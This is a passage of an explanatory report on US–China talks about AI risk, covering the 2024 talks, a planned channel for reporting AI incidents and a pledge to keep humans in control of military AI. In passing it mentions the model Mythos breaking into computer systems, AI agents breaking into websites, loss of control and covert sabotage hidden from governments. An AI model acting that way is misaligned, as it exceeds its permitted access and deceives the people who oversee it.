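The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the dangers of AI, but they haven't agreed on anything close to MAIM or restraint. Their talks in Switzerland in 2024 failed when the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear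 weapons. Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping on 25 September, the White House announced further talks and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that he also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

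The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The Chinese state-linked commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists similar questions, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The governments would need to answer that question to set a clear threshold for sabotage.

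A working communication channel between governments could help each one tell an accident from an attack, which would reduce the risk of mistaken retaliation. It would be less useful against covert sabotage, because the saboteur would have little reason to tell the truth.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge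 of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how it would check the other's compliance.

The competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

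The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether the round took place. The measures they have announced don't let either side inspect the other's data centres, and they don't limit how far ahead the leader may get.
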